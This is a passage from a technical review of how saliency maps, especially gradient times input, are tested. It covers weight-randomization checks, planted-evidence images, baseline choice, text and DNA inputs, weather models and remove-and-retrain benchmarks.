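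The outline in a gradient times input map fails by this standard. The best measurement, 0.42 on non-zero MNIST pixels, comes from integrated gradients, but it matches what the shared input factor alone would produce. This supports the third view's claim that the outline comes from the image.

The evidence that the signs reflect the model's reasoning is weaker, because random output weights alone can change the signs. Gupta and Arora's digit maps, in which the signs changed sensibly with the class, are better evidence than the randomization test.

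## What is left when the input factor is dropped or held constant

The most direct way to find out how much of a map comes from the photograph is to compute it with and without multiplying by the pixel values. Other experiments keep the multiplication but control for image copying, either by comparing maps of the same image for several labels or by using inputs such as sentences and DNA, which contain no picture to copy.

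### Maps with and without the multiplier

Integrated gradients suits this comparison because its two steps, averaging the gradients and then multiplying, are easy to separate. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) made maps with and without the multiplication while randomizing an Inception network from the top layer down, with ten random draws at each layer.

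Once randomization reached the third layer, the maps looked random without the multiplier but still showed the image with it. The SSIM between maps from the original and randomized models was about half as high without the multiplier. The signed rank correlation fell close to zero in both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized, and stayed there.

The two versions share the same network, random weights and averaging, so only the multiplication can explain the difference between them. Comparing integrated gradients with the plain gradient does not isolate the multiplication, because those methods also differ in the averaging.

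SSIM depends on how the maps are scaled, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues don't report their scaling, so their SSIM values don't establish that the multiplier supplies half of the structure. Multiplying by the image also makes the attribution scores more uneven, which can raise SSIM even where two maps share little detail. The signed correlation can't isolate the multiplier's contribution either, because random output weights push it to zero with or without the multiplier. The appearance of the maps is therefore better evidence, and it agrees with Sundararajan and Taly's finding that the similarity left on non-black MNIST pixels was about what multiplication by the image produces on its own.

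All these measurements used integrated gradients. Kokhlikyan and colleagues extended the conclusion to gradient times input and DeepLIFT because these methods use the same kind of multiplier, which doesn't depend on the weights. For gradient times input, dropping the multiplier leaves the plain gradient, and Adebayo and colleagues had already found that gradient maps change when the weights are randomized, while product maps still show the bird. The extension is reasonable, though the size of the effect may differ.

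Leaving out the multiplier doesn't guarantee that a map will respond to the weights. Guided backpropagation never multiplies by the input, and it still fails the test because of how it alters the gradients.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed infidelity, the error score from Yeh and colleagues. For the trained network, it was 2.84 with the multiplier and 0.0001 without. They perturbed the image with slight noise to score the version without the multiplier, but used the whole step from the image to the baseline to score the version with it. The two scores therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that the version without the multiplier is better.

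The predicted change for that whole step is the sum of all the scores, which should equal the actual change exactly because integrated gradients satisfies completeness. The 2.84 is essentially the numerical error from averaging too few gradients, and neither it nor the 12.7 million that the error reached after randomization measures imprinting. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the increase to a less smooth function and a less accurate average.

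### What the gradient alone leaves out

Dropping the multiplier removes the structure copied from the input image, but it also changes what the map measures, turning what Ancona and colleagues call a global attribution into a local one.

An experiment with only three inputs shows how much the gradient and gradient times input can differ. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection whose state consists of three numbers. Its forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). Because the system's equations are known, the researchers could calculate the true derivatives, and their products with the state, without using the network.

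Across 500 states, signed gradient scores were nearly uncorrelated with the signed scores of gradient times input and its LRP relatives (between −0.08 and 0.02). Yet the magnitudes of each method's scores correlated strongly with the reference built for that kind of method (0.86 to 0.99, excluding one LRP variant) and only weakly with the reference built for the other kind (0.19 to 0.33).

Some of the agreement between gradient times input and its reference is automatic, because both are multiplied by the same state. But the gradient alone also matched the true derivatives, so the network had learned them reasonably well. The gradient and the product are both correct but almost uncorrelated, so the choice between them has to depend on what the user wants to know.

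In the Lorenz system, the product can also miss sensitivity that the gradient captures. The forecast is most sensitive to two of the variables when both are near zero, since a small push there can send the system into the other half of its butterfly-shaped path. The gradient is largest in this region, but the product gives the two variables very little weight because it multiplies the gradient by values close to zero.

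Whether the gradient scores better with or without the input factor depends on the test. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained a fully connected and a convolutional network to identify the decade of a simulated global temperature map. They rated each saliency method by how much it improved on a random saliency map. The gradient and its smoothed versions did better on weight randomization with both networks. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and one form of LRP did better on "faithfulness", which the researchers tested by replacing grid points and recording the effect on the prediction.

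The faithfulness test measures almost exactly what the product is meant to estimate, so this is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it seems. Bommer and colleagues acknowledged that gradient maps were bound to do worse on the test. They also pointed out a drawback of multiplying by the input. Because they had standardized the temperatures, a place near its average temperature had a value close to zero and got a score close to zero, however sensitive the network was to it.

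### Keeping the sign and dropping the size

A compromise is to keep the sign of the input and discard its size:

sign(x_i) · ∂S/∂x_i

Lee and Chang (2021) proposed Gradient * Sign-of-Input in *Attribution Mask*. It multiplies each pixel's derivative by the sign of the pixel's value, so the score is positive when the two have the same sign, and a larger pixel value no longer makes the score larger.

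In an absolute-value map, the result is the absolute gradient map with any pixels whose input value is exactly zero blanked out. A signed map can still contain a crude copy of the photograph. In the earlier strip of three dark and three bright pixels, with mid-grey coded as zero and a derivative of 0.5 everywhere, the scores are −0.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so the edge appears even though the gradient is the same at every pixel.

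This copy disappears, however, when the gradient is noisy. If each derivative is equally likely to be positive or negative, and is unrelated to the image, reversing some of the signs produces the same kind of noise. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so the sign version should remove most of the imprinting there.

Lee and Chang's test can't show whether the remaining scores are informative. They turned each map into a mask with values from 0 to 1, multiplied the image by it, gave the result to the same network and repeated the process. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to between 99.8% and 99.9%. But they made each mask for the image's true label, which the network wouldn't normally know, so the mask could have revealed that label.

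A mask can lead a network to give a high probability to a label that it rejects for the full image. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, optimized masks for such labels. One network gave a photograph of a bird a probability of at most 0.00001 of being a frog. When they revealed the photograph's pixels in the order set by a "frog" mask, with grey elsewhere, that probability averaged about 0.71.

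Retraining classifiers on partly masked images gives mixed evidence. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) ranks pixels by the sign version, using the logit of the predicted label. For ordinary fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the ranking was no better than a random one. For an ordinary ResNet18, it did better than the absolute gradient when the test involved fewer than half the pixels. Removing the size of the input factor may therefore leave useful information in one network and almost none in another.

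### Letting the labels compete

The photograph is the same for every label, so the maps for different labels can differ only because of their gradients. Gupta and Arora based their competitive version of gradient times input on this fact. They reasoned that if a pixel supports "gazelle" but supports "goat" even more, and the network still prefers "gazelle", the pixel is probably not a good explanation for "gazelle".

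The method keeps a pixel's score for the chosen label if the score is positive and higher than every other label's, or negative and lower than every other label's. Otherwise it sets the score to zero. In colour images, it applies this rule separately to the red, green and blue values.

Here are four pixels and three labels, with A as the chosen label.

| Pixel value | Gradients for A, B, C | Scores for A, B, C | Final score for A |
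|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 4, −2 | 3, 2, −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4, 6, −2 | 2, 3, −1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 6, 4, −2 | −3, −2, 1 | −3 |
| −0.5 | 4, 6, −2 | −2, −3, 1 | 0 |

Changing the pixel from 0.5 to −0.5 reverses the sign of the scores, but A keeps the pixel in the same cases as before. Whether a non-zero pixel is kept depends only on the gradients. However, a kept pixel's score is still its gradient times its value, so brightness can affect the final map. Showing every kept pixel at the same strength would avoid this, but Gupta and Arora displayed the scores themselves.

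They tested the method on a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. With the trained weights, they found its maps comparable in quality to those from ordinary gradient times input. When they randomized any single layer, the competitive map of a bird became almost blank, while the ordinary map still showed the bird. In the cascading test, randomizing only the output layer blanked the competitive map. The same happened when they displayed absolute values after randomizing single layers.

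Competition also helped LRP on a VGG-16, where the map showed less of the bird but did not go blank. In the MNIST version of AlexNet trained on shuffled labels, the ordinary map of a 3 still showed the digit, but the competitive map did not. Gupta and Arora judged all these results by looking at example maps and gave no similarity scores.

### Why the map goes blank

Their explanation for the blank maps is that if k labels have random gradients, each is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so a label other than the chosen one does so with probability 1 − 1/k.

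This counts only the highest scores, but the rule also keeps the lowest negative ones. If the gradients are independent between labels and as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of survival is

(2/k) × (1 − 1/2^k)

The second factor allows for cases where the highest score isn't positive or the lowest isn't negative.

| Number of labels | 1/k | Chance of survival under the full rule |
|---|---|---|
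| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

A VGG-19 input has 150,528 colour values, so the method would keep only about 300 of them in a network with random gradients and 1,000 labels. With two labels, it would keep three quarters, and an untrained network's map could still show the bird clearly. The method's success in the randomization test therefore depends heavily on the number of labels in ImageNet.

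The blank map after randomizing the output layer is even weaker evidence. Random output weights give no label an advantage over another at any pixel, so the chosen label should lose nearly all its pixels even if all the layers below keep what they learned.

A method that only copied the photograph could pass a test that randomizes the weights. Suppose each label's map is the photograph multiplied by one number, and the chosen label has the largest number in the trained network. The chosen label then wins every non-zero pixel, and its competitive map is a perfect copy of the photograph. If random numbers replace the trained ones and there are 1,000 labels, the chosen label has the highest positive or lowest negative number in only about 2 of every 1,000 draws. In the rest, its map is blank, so the method appears to respond to the weights.

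A map that goes blank when the weights are randomized shows that the chosen label had an advantage over the others that disappeared with the trained weights, but this alone doesn't show that the map reflects what the network learned. The position of the surviving pixels in the trained network would be stronger evidence. If they cluster on the bird's beak and avoid an equally bright branch, the gradients must be responsible, because the magnitude of a pixel's value doesn't affect whether it survives. A fair visual comparison would show the same number of pixels from the trained and randomized networks, so that the maps couldn't look different merely because one was emptier.

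Gupta and Arora offered a reason why competition should leave much of the trained network's map intact. They observed that the chosen label's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, which requires its gradient to align better with the image. In simulations of two labels that shared half their features, a substantial part of the chosen label's total remained after the competition, both in the shared half and in the rest.

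Gupta and Arora also argued that if each label concentrates its scores on 20% of the pixels, two labels should compete over only 4%, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This assumes that the locations of the two labels' large scores are independent. The real overlap is probably larger, because every map contains the same input factor, which makes large scores more likely at the same pixels. In their own digit maps, the 3 was visible for every label.

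In a 2022 paper, Gupta and colleagues suggest a stricter check. A saliency method should produce a map for every label, including ones the network rejects, and the strength of the evidence in each map should match the probability the network gives that label. They measure this strength by revealing the highest-scoring pixels on a grey background. For the competitive method, one could take an image of a 3, reveal only the pixels the method assigns to "7", and see whether the network classifies the result as "7". If it did, the map for "3" would also be less trustworthy, no matter how blank it became after randomization.

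### Sentences

The input factor has much less to copy in text than in images, because a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as an embedding, a list of numbers with no visible shape. Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients for every embedding number, then added up the scores within each token to get one score for "fantastic" and one for "movie".

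After the layers were randomized, the token scores looked arbitrary both with and without the multiplier, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero in both cases. The paper concludes that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images.

Adding up each token's scores explains part of this. If the gradient for a token is random noise with standard deviation σ, and the embedding is x, the token's total score has a standard deviation of σ times the length of x. The embedding therefore affects the typical size of the score only through its length. If the embeddings are about equally long, the multiplier gives no token an advantage. Kokhlikyan and colleagues likewise attributed the weak effect to small variation in the multipliers and to scores that cancel in the sum.

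The contrast between text and images is less striking when both are judged by the same measure. The comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Like the signed rank correlation, cosine similarity should average zero as soon as the output weights are random. The rank correlation fell to about zero for both text and images. It varied more for text, which is unsurprising in short sentences. With seven tokens, the correlation between two unrelated rankings typically differs from zero by about 0.4.

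The text experiment is good evidence that multiplying by the input doesn't produce a recognisable pattern when the input has none, but it doesn't show that the token scores reflect what BERT learned.

### DNA letters

In the DNA experiment of Shrikumar and colleagues, the input factor is constant. Each position has four inputs, one each for A, C, G and T, and the letter present is always coded as 1, so the product is the gradient at that letter.

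Each sequence was 200 letters long. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, while negative sequences contained only one of them, once or twice. The convolutional network separated the classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the sequence that Shrikumar and colleagues plotted, gradient times input missed the GATA pattern.

They blamed the gradient, which can be zero at an input that matters. A simple function shows how this could happen when two patterns must occur together. Let a and b be the strengths of the two patterns, and let the network's score be the smaller of them, which a ReLU network can compute as

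a − ReLU(a − b)

If GATA has a strength of 1.2 and CAGATG has 0.8, the score is 0.8. A slight change in GATA's strength doesn't change the score, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying by an input of 1 leaves it at zero. Yet deleting GATA would reduce the score to 0. Their network may not have computed exactly this, but the example shows that the product can miss necessary evidence even without imprinting.

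Another problem with this scheme, called one-hot coding, is that the four inputs at a position always add up to 1. Subtracting a constant from all four weights and adding it to the bias therefore changes the gradients without changing the output for any possible sequence.

| Letter present | Output with either set of weights | Score with weights 1, 0, 0, 0 | Score with weights 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
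|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C, G or T | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The second set of weights has a bias of 0.25. An absolute-value map would mark a C for the second model and leave it blank for the first, although the two models behave identically. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended subtracting the average of the four weights from each one, which compares each letter with the average letter. A similar ambiguity arises in images when one changes which shade counts as zero.

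### Weather maps compared with their own inputs

Another way to look for imprinting is to compare the scores directly with the input. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting weather models that pass information between points on the globe. The forecasting model takes two past states of the atmosphere as input, with about 4.8 million values in 166 fields such as temperature at a given height. Each map explains one predicted value, such as rainfall at a single place.

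They randomized all the weights at once, with five different seeds, and made four comparisons:

- the trained model's scores with those of the random models
- the random models' scores with one another
- the trained model's scores with the input
- the random models' scores with the input

They used integrated gradients on two forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020. The random models' scores resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's scores. The spatial pattern of the scores was almost uncorrelated with the input. They repeated the tests on 50 randomly chosen predictions and 50 with large errors, and found that gradient times input was about as sensitive to the weights as integrated gradients.

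Comparing the random models with one another is a useful control that the photograph experiments mostly lacked. It measures how similar two maps are when neither model has learned anything, so if the random models' maps are less similar to the trained model's map than to one another, that indicates an effect of training. However, the weather model has a direct connection that copies the target's previous value to the output, which probably makes the random models' maps more similar to one another because it contributes the same derivative in each.

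The near-zero correlation with the input does not rule out that the map copies the input. The model received standardized inputs, with an average of about zero, so the covariance between an input x_i and its score x_i g_i is roughly the average of x_i² g_i. If the gradient g_i is positive as often as it is negative, and is unrelated to the size of the input, this average is zero. A photograph multiplied by pure noise would also have a near-zero correlation with the original, though the photograph would still be visible. The weather model's output also depends mainly on the area around its target, so most of the 4.8 million scores are close to zero even where the input is large.

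However, when Lucatelli and colleagues ranked the fields by total absolute score and again by total absolute input value, the two rankings were correlated. This would be expected if larger inputs raise the scores, but a field with large values might also matter more to the forecast.

They tried to separate these possibilities by setting one field at a time to its average and recording how much the prediction changed. They then correlated these changes with each field's share of the scores and, as a control, with its share of the input's total size. Integrated gradients predicted the changes better than input size did, and they judged that gradient times input also did well. They got similar results when they removed fields and single values in order of importance.

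This is better evidence for the product than the correlation with the input is, because the control uses the input factor without the gradient. Scores that merely copied the input should have done no better than input size. The test favours the product in one respect, because setting a standardized value to its average sets it to zero, which is the method's baseline.

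## Whether the maps show evidence whose location is known

With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows for certain which pixels a classifier relied on, so nobody can be sure whether its saliency map is right. Some researchers therefore build images in which they control which pixels decide the answer, train a network on them, and check its maps. A map can fail this test by missing those pixels or by highlighting pixels that can't affect the answer.

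### Black squares that score zero

Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, took 4,000 photographs from Imagenette and put a black square on a random 2,000 of them. They trained a network with three convolutional layers to detect the squares, and it classified 99.8% of the test images correctly. Nothing else in a photograph indicated whether it had a square, so an accurate map should mark the square.

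Brocki and Chung tested Rectified Gradient, which Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* It works back from the logit like the ordinary gradient, but a unit passes the gradient on only if its activity times the gradient reaching it exceeds a threshold. The last step multiplies the result by the pixel values. Every pixel inside the squares got a score of exactly zero. When Brocki and Chung left out this multiplication, the map highlighted the squares.

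Gradient times input ends with the same multiplication, so if black is coded as zero, it must also give the squares a score of zero whatever the derivatives are, as with Smilkov and colleagues' black ball. The experiment doesn't measure how well the plain gradient would mark the squares, because Rectified Gradient without its last step is still a thresholded gradient.

Suppose a small network detects the square by comparing a pixel a beside it with a pixel q inside it, and its logit is a − q. With a = 0.8 and q = 0 (black), the derivatives are 1 and −1, and the products are 0.8 and 0. The products add up to the logit, so completeness holds, but the map marks only the pixel beside the square. A defender can say that this is correct relative to black, because setting a black pixel to black changes nothing, but someone using the map to find out what the network detects would still look in the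 wrong place.

### Sunglasses and grey owls

Brocki and Chung found the same pattern in photographs of faces. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They computed the maps from the similarity between a face's code and a code for "eyeglasses" instead of from a logit. The Rectified Gradient maps left dark sunglasses blank and highlighted the areas around them, much as the two-pixel detector would. The lenses stood out more clearly without the multiplication.

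Centring the pixel values, as many ImageNet classifiers do, only changes the suppressed shade from black to mid-grey. Brocki and Chung showed this with a ResNet-50 and photographs of great grey owls, whose plumage is close to mid-grey. Image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so no pixel is exactly at the midpoint of 127.5, but a pixel of 127 gets only 1/255 of the score of a white pixel with the same derivative.

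These two examples are weaker evidence than the squares because nobody planted the sunglasses or the owls. A network might recognise glasses partly by their frames, or an owl partly by the forest. Brocki and Chung also plotted scores against pixel values and found that the scores approached zero as the pixel values did, but the formula guarantees this.

They considered the argument that multiplication reduces noise when the object is bright. They answered that anyone who knows the object is bright should build that knowledge into the model.

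### The same predictions with different maps

The six-pixel strip showed that recoding an image can change a linear model's product map without changing the model's output. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) extended this result to networks with several layers.

Take a first-layer unit that computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is its bias. Add the same vector m to every image, and change the bias to b − w·m. The unit then receives

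w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is what it received before. If every first-layer unit gets this correction, all later layers behave as before, so the logits and the derivatives stay the same. The gradient times input score does not. Writing g_i for the derivative at pixel i, it becomes

(x_i + m_i) · g_i = x_i · g_i + m_i · g_i

The last term comes from a shift that the network has completely cancelled.

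Kindermans and colleagues compared saliency maps from two versions of a fully connected ReLU network that was 98.3% accurate on MNIST. One version received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input gave different ones.

For digits, only the strokes can get a score in the first version. In the second, white is zero, so the fully white strokes get no score and the background can be marked instead. Apart from grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, the two maps have no marked pixels in common.

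The shift doesn't have to be uniform. To give pixel i of a particular image any desired score s_i, one can choose

m_i = s_i / g_i − x_i

If a pixel has a value of 0.2 and a derivative of 0.5, giving it a score of 0.15 requires shifting its value by 0.1, to 0.3, because 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Kindermans and colleagues chose the shift to produce a hand-drawn cat, but kept it between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit remained visible. The product map for the digit then showed a cat. Nobody would prepare images this way by accident, so this example is weak evidence of how often ordinary maps mislead. It does prove that a picture can appear in the map without affecting any prediction.

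### Whether a better baseline solves the problem

Defenders have a good reply to the constant shift. A contribution is always relative to a baseline, and changing the pixel range from 0–1 to −1–0 while keeping a baseline of zero replaces a black baseline with a white one. The two maps differ because they compare the digit with different pictures. The remedy is to state the baseline b_i openly and use the score

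(x_i − b_i) · g_i

If the baseline shifts along with the images, m_i cancels and the map stays the same.

Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this for integrated gradients. A black baseline gave the same maps for both pixel ranges, while a baseline of zero didn't. But the black baseline failed when they added a checkered pattern to every image. They had defined it as a uniform image filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which no longer corresponds to the original black image once every image contains the pattern. Adding the pattern to the baseline would have worked. The algebra is therefore an argument against fixed rules for choosing a baseline more than against baselines themselves, but the user has to choose the baseline because the saliency method doesn't supply one.

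Choosing a baseline is hard because any baseline of a single colour hides evidence of that colour. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, a black pixel scores −0.5 · g_i, so the black squares can appear in the map, but a mid-grey square would vanish. The experimenter can tell that grey is suitable here only because they already know that the evidence is black.

The same photograph without its square would match the question more closely. If the square covers a pixel of value p_i, the score is −p_i · g_i, which estimates the effect of adding the square. But this second photograph is available only in an experiment. The scores inside the black square would also be larger where the hidden part of the photograph was brighter, so the map could show traces of a picture that the network never received.

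Averaging gradient times input over many baselines doesn't remove the blind spot either. The derivative is always taken at the actual image, so the average score equals the score for the average baseline, and a pixel that matches the average baseline still scores zero. Integrated gradients recomputes the derivatives along a different line for each baseline, so it can give that pixel a nonzero score.

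In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) provide a test of how much the baseline matters. They used computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 solid objects on a grey surface, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For each simple question, the map should mark the one object the question is about. They measured the share of the total score that fell on that object and the share of top-ranked pixels that did.

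Integrated gradients reached only 0.27 on both measures with a baseline of zero, and did best with the average colour as the baseline. This supports the defenders' reply, but part of the improvement may come from the multiplier alone. The average colour and the empty surface are both grey, so the multiplier is small over much of the background in any network, trained or untrained.

Gradient times input did slightly worse than the plain gradient at finding the target object. Arras and colleagues had scaled the pixels from 0 to 1, and they expected that centring them on zero would have improved gradient times input by pushing the background towards zero. The improvement would have come from multiplying by near-zero pixel values, which hides the background whether or not the network ignored it.

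### A patch that cannot matter

The opposite error is to mark pixels that can't help with the decision. Kim and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random noise, then trained a new network. Its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% without the patch. Since the patch was the same in every image, it couldn't help to tell a cat from a truck. They added up the absolute scores that fell on it, which should be close to zero. (The patch covers about 10% of the image, so a uniform map would put about 10% of its total there.)

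They published the amounts as box plots and described the ranking in words. To make the comparison fairer, they removed low scores from the other methods' maps so that those maps were about as sparse as the Rectified Gradient maps.

| Method | Multiplies by the input or its difference from a baseline | Score on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient, with smoother handling of pooling layers | Yes | Lowest |
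| Rectified Gradient | Yes | Low |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Low |
| Gradient times input | Yes | More than trivial |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | More than trivial |
| Plain gradient | No | More than trivial |
| SmoothGrad | No | More than trivial |
| Guided backpropagation | No | More than trivial |

Multiplication by the input doesn't explain this ranking, because the best and worst methods both use it. The plain gradient was already non-zero on the patch. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the gradient flowing back through every active ReLU unit, including those activated by irrelevant parts of the image.

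However, the input factor could easily have changed the result. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so few of the random values in the patch would have been close to zero. If the patch had been plain mid-grey, which is zero on this scale, gradient times input would have given it a score of zero and passed the test perfectly. It misses a black square for the same reason when black is zero.

A score on the patch is also not necessarily a mistake, because a network that always sees the patch can use it as a constant. Suppose the logit is x_1 + 0.5p, where the patch pixel p is always 0.8. The patch then adds 0.4 to the logit of every image, and gradient times input correctly gives it 0.4. However, the patch can't explain why two images got different labels. Kim and colleagues concluded that the methods with non-trivial scores "may not be working in a reasonable manner", which is too strong if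 the aim is to account for the logit.

An average training image would be a better baseline here. It contains the patch, so the patch would score exactly zero. It would also be brighter than black where Brocki and Chung put their squares, so the squares could appear in the map. This baseline would handle both planted tests, although it could still miss an owl whose feathers were close to the average colour.

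The grey background in Arras and colleagues' scenes carries no information about the answer, yet gradient times input put at most 73% of its total score on objects of any kind, on average, leaving at least 27% on the background. LRP and integrated gradients with the average-colour baseline put more than 90% on objects.

### Comparing the map with the picture itself

A map can also do well on a location test because the evidence stands out in the photograph. Clark, Wilming and Haufe included a control for this in *XAI-TRIS* (2023). They built 64-by-64-pixel images containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on various backgrounds and trained networks to classify them. They scored the saliency maps alongside maps made without a network, including the output of edge filters, random numbers, and the test image with its negative values removed.

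In some tasks, these controls matched or beat the saliency methods. When the shapes could appear anywhere on a background of smoothed noise, a simple edge filter beat nearly every method. Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes in this task were unusually conspicuous. Their main results cover integrated gradients and LRP but not gradient times input, so they don't show how the product compares with a copy of the picture. They do add measurements to the earlier finding that an edge detector can mark the right place.

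Clark and colleagues count a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the label, but using other pixels may also help a network. If one pixel contains part of the shape plus some background brightness, and another contains only the background brightness, subtracting the second from the first isolates the shape. The second pixel is statistically unrelated to the label on its own, but it does affect the logit. A method that marks it would score lower on this test, even though the network does use that pixel.

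### Planted backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested gradient times input on networks that relied on the background. They cut birds and dogs out of photographs, put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a ReLU network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, so it had clearly learned to use them.

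They compared each map with two masks, using SSIM and averaging over 190 images. One mask marks the whole background equally and leaves the animal blank. The other is the same mask weighted by the map the method gives for the background alone.

| Method | Uniform background mask | Mask weighted by the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.85 |
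| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| ε-LRP | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The product did better than the plain gradient on the uniform mask by 0.07, a large gap compared with the standard errors of 0.012 and 0.019. This is the best result for gradient times input in any of the tests with planted evidence, but the photograph may have helped. A sky is bright and smooth, so multiplying by it can make a map brighter and smoother in the region that the mask marks. Adebayo and colleagues checked that random Gaussian maps score almost zero, but a photograph multiplied by noise would have been a more useful control. Their formula for the product also takes the absolute value of the derivative before multiplying, so the sign of any negative score comes from the pixel values, not the network.

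The weighted mask gives gradient times input a slight advantage, because the map and the mask are both multiplied by the same background pixels. The advantage can't be large, since the plain gradient isn't multiplied by those pixels and still reached 0.83.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. The study included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but not gradient times input.

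| Maps shown | Median rating, normal classifier | Median rating, classifier relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

The median rating fell by two points for the faulty classifier with the two methods that don't multiply by the input. It didn't change with integrated gradients, although most participants said those maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. Integrated gradients used a black baseline, so its maps contained the same input factor as gradient times input would if black were zero. The study doesn't isolate that factor, because integrated gradients also averages the derivatives, but the unchanged rating is what one would expect if the dog's outline remained visible in the map of a classifier that relied on the background.

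## Whether a retrained classifier misses the highlighted pixels

One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest from every image and train a new classifier on what is left. If the new classifier does much worse, the deleted pixels probably held information that the task needs. This test can be run even on ordinary photographs, where no one has inserted a known feature for the map to highlight. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) called it remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

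### From a ranking to a new classifier

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Make a saliency map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average value of their colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

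Hooker and colleagues repeated the last step five times for each setting and averaged the results. A lower accuracy counts in the map's favour.

Retraining takes a lot of computation, but without it the results are hard to interpret. A ResNet-50 that classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly gets about 0.5% right when a random 90% of the pixels are replaced with the average colour. Such pictures are unlike anything it saw in training, so the drop doesn't show that the missing pixels were important. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reaches 63.53%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so a random tenth of them preserves much of the picture.

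Hooker and colleagues also checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They deleted the 12 uninformative inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative ones had gone first. With retraining, it didn't fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and only informative ones were left to delete.

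### The methods in the original benchmark

Hooker and colleagues did not test gradient times input, so this benchmark is not direct evidence against it. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation, and warned against generalizing results for the last two to similar methods.

They also tested versions that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of each pixel's 15 scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. As controls that did not use the network, they tested a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them.

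The table gives the accuracy of the new classifiers, in percent, after 90% of the pixels are deleted. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains pictures of dishes.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
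| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

The three basic methods generally did worse than random deletion and no better than the Sobel filter. The paper's claim that they did worse than random deletion at every fraction of deleted pixels is slightly too strong. With 10% of the pixels deleted on ImageNet, guided backpropagation did a little better, leaving an accuracy of 72.29% compared with 72.65% for random deletion. The basic methods also beat the Sobel filter in a few of the milder settings.

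Integrated gradients, the method in the table most similar to gradient times input, did worse than the plain gradient on all three collections. Multiplying by the input may be the reason, but integrated gradients also averages the derivatives, and the way Hooker and colleagues ranked the scores makes the comparison harder to interpret.

### Why the basic methods did worse than random

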